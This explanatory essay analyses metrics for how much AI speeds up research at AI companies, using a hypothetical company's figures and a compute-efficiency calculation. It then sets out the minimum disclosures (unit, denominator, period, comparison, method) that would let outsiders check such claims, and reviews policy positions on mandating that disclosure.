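| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of merged lines | 30% | 85% |
| Researchers' time spent writing code | 40% | 10% |
| Researchers' time spent instructing AI and checking its work | 5% | 30% |
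| Experiments completed per researcher | 40 | 100 |
| Compute needed for a fixed test score, compared with a year earlier | One-third | One-sixth |

AI's share of the code shows heavy use but doesn't measure speed. The time records weaken any claim that AI has freed researchers to think. In a 40-hour week, researchers spend 12 fewer hours writing code but 10 more hours instructing the AI and checking its work, so they gain only two hours for other work. They may still get far more done in the hours they spend on code, which would explain the rise in experiments. But the extra experiments could be smaller or less useful than earlier ones.

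The compute reading is the best evidence of faster research here. If it had stayed at one-third in Year 2, the company would have been improving its methods no faster than before. AI might still have helped, because progress could have slowed without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise says that more automation may simply be necessary to maintain the current pace.

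A reading of one-sixth means research sped up but did not double in speed. At Year 1's pace, a sixfold gain would have taken ln 6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.63 years, so progress was about 1.6 times as fast as in Year 1.

To judge whether AI was the cause, readers need at least one more number, the compute available for experiments. The company's five readings are the same whether that compute stayed flat or grew 2.5-fold. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how much the difference matters, if we ignore diminishing returns. If compute stayed flat, researchers must have become about 2.4 times as productive (1.63^(1/0.55)). If it grew 2.5-fold, enough to run all the extra experiments at the old size, the added compute would explain a factor of 1.51 by itself (2.5^0.45), and researchers would have needed to become only about 1.15 times as productive.

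Good measurements can also fail to predict future progress. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do nearly all research tasks while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limits progress. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but could speed up research greatly.

### The least a company would have to publish

Outsiders can check a figure only if the company states five things:

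- **Unit.** AI's share of code could be a share of lines or of commits, and its share of computing could be in tokens or chip-hours.
- **Denominator.** OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that 80.6 percent of individual users had made a request estimated to need more than 30 minutes of a person's time. That is a share of users, and the share of requests could be much lower.
- **Period.** AI use changes so fast that a figure without a month is hard to interpret.
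- **Comparison.** A rise needs a starting level, and a claim about effect also needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI.
- **Who measured it, and how.** Staff estimates, an AI classifier and an outside auditor deserve different amounts of trust.

The last item is easily left out. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff "experienced" a mean productivity uplift of 4x, although the staff had only estimated it.

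The imaginary company could meet all five requirements in a few lines, such as "From January to December of Year 2, the number of operations needed to train a model to a score of 70 on our fixed test fell to one-sixth of its January level. In Year 1 it fell to one-third. Compute for experiments grew 2.5-fold and the number of researchers did not change. An outside auditor repeated the calculation." A reader could still doubt that AI caused the gain, but would know how much of it the extra compute might explain.

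Most published figures come from the companies themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* objects that the company selling the agent also measures its success. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's September figures had no named author, but called them unusually granular. The bias could go either way, since a company that expects regulation has reason to understate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations collect some of the data by a standard method, which would also make companies easier to compare.

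Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on compute could reveal a new training run long before release, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to automate faster. They recommend delays, summaries and normalized figures, with the sensitive details going to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements. CSET describes a similar arrangement, with details for the government and a more general report for the public. It also notes that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, so secrecy isn't always meant to protect research.

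Organizations disagree about how much disclosure the law should require. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that the public interest in company data on automated R&D outweighs commercial sensitivity, but it opposes a legal duty to publish the data and would limit mandates to matters of risk, such as safety incidents. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. One practical objection raised at CSET's workshop was that strict rules might lead companies' lawyers to stop them from sharing some information with government informally, as they do now. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated R&D.

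Four of the five items are easy to disclose, because the unit, denominator, period and method of measurement reveal almost nothing a competitor could use. The comparison is harder because it may involve compute, but a company could publish a ratio and keep the absolute amounts secret. In the example, knowing that compute for experiments grew 2.5-fold is enough for readers to tell whether researchers' productivity rose 15 percent or 2.4-fold. If even the ratio is too sensitive, an outside reviewer can examine it and publish a conclusion, as METR did at Anthropic, but readers then have to trust the reviewer about evidence they can't see.
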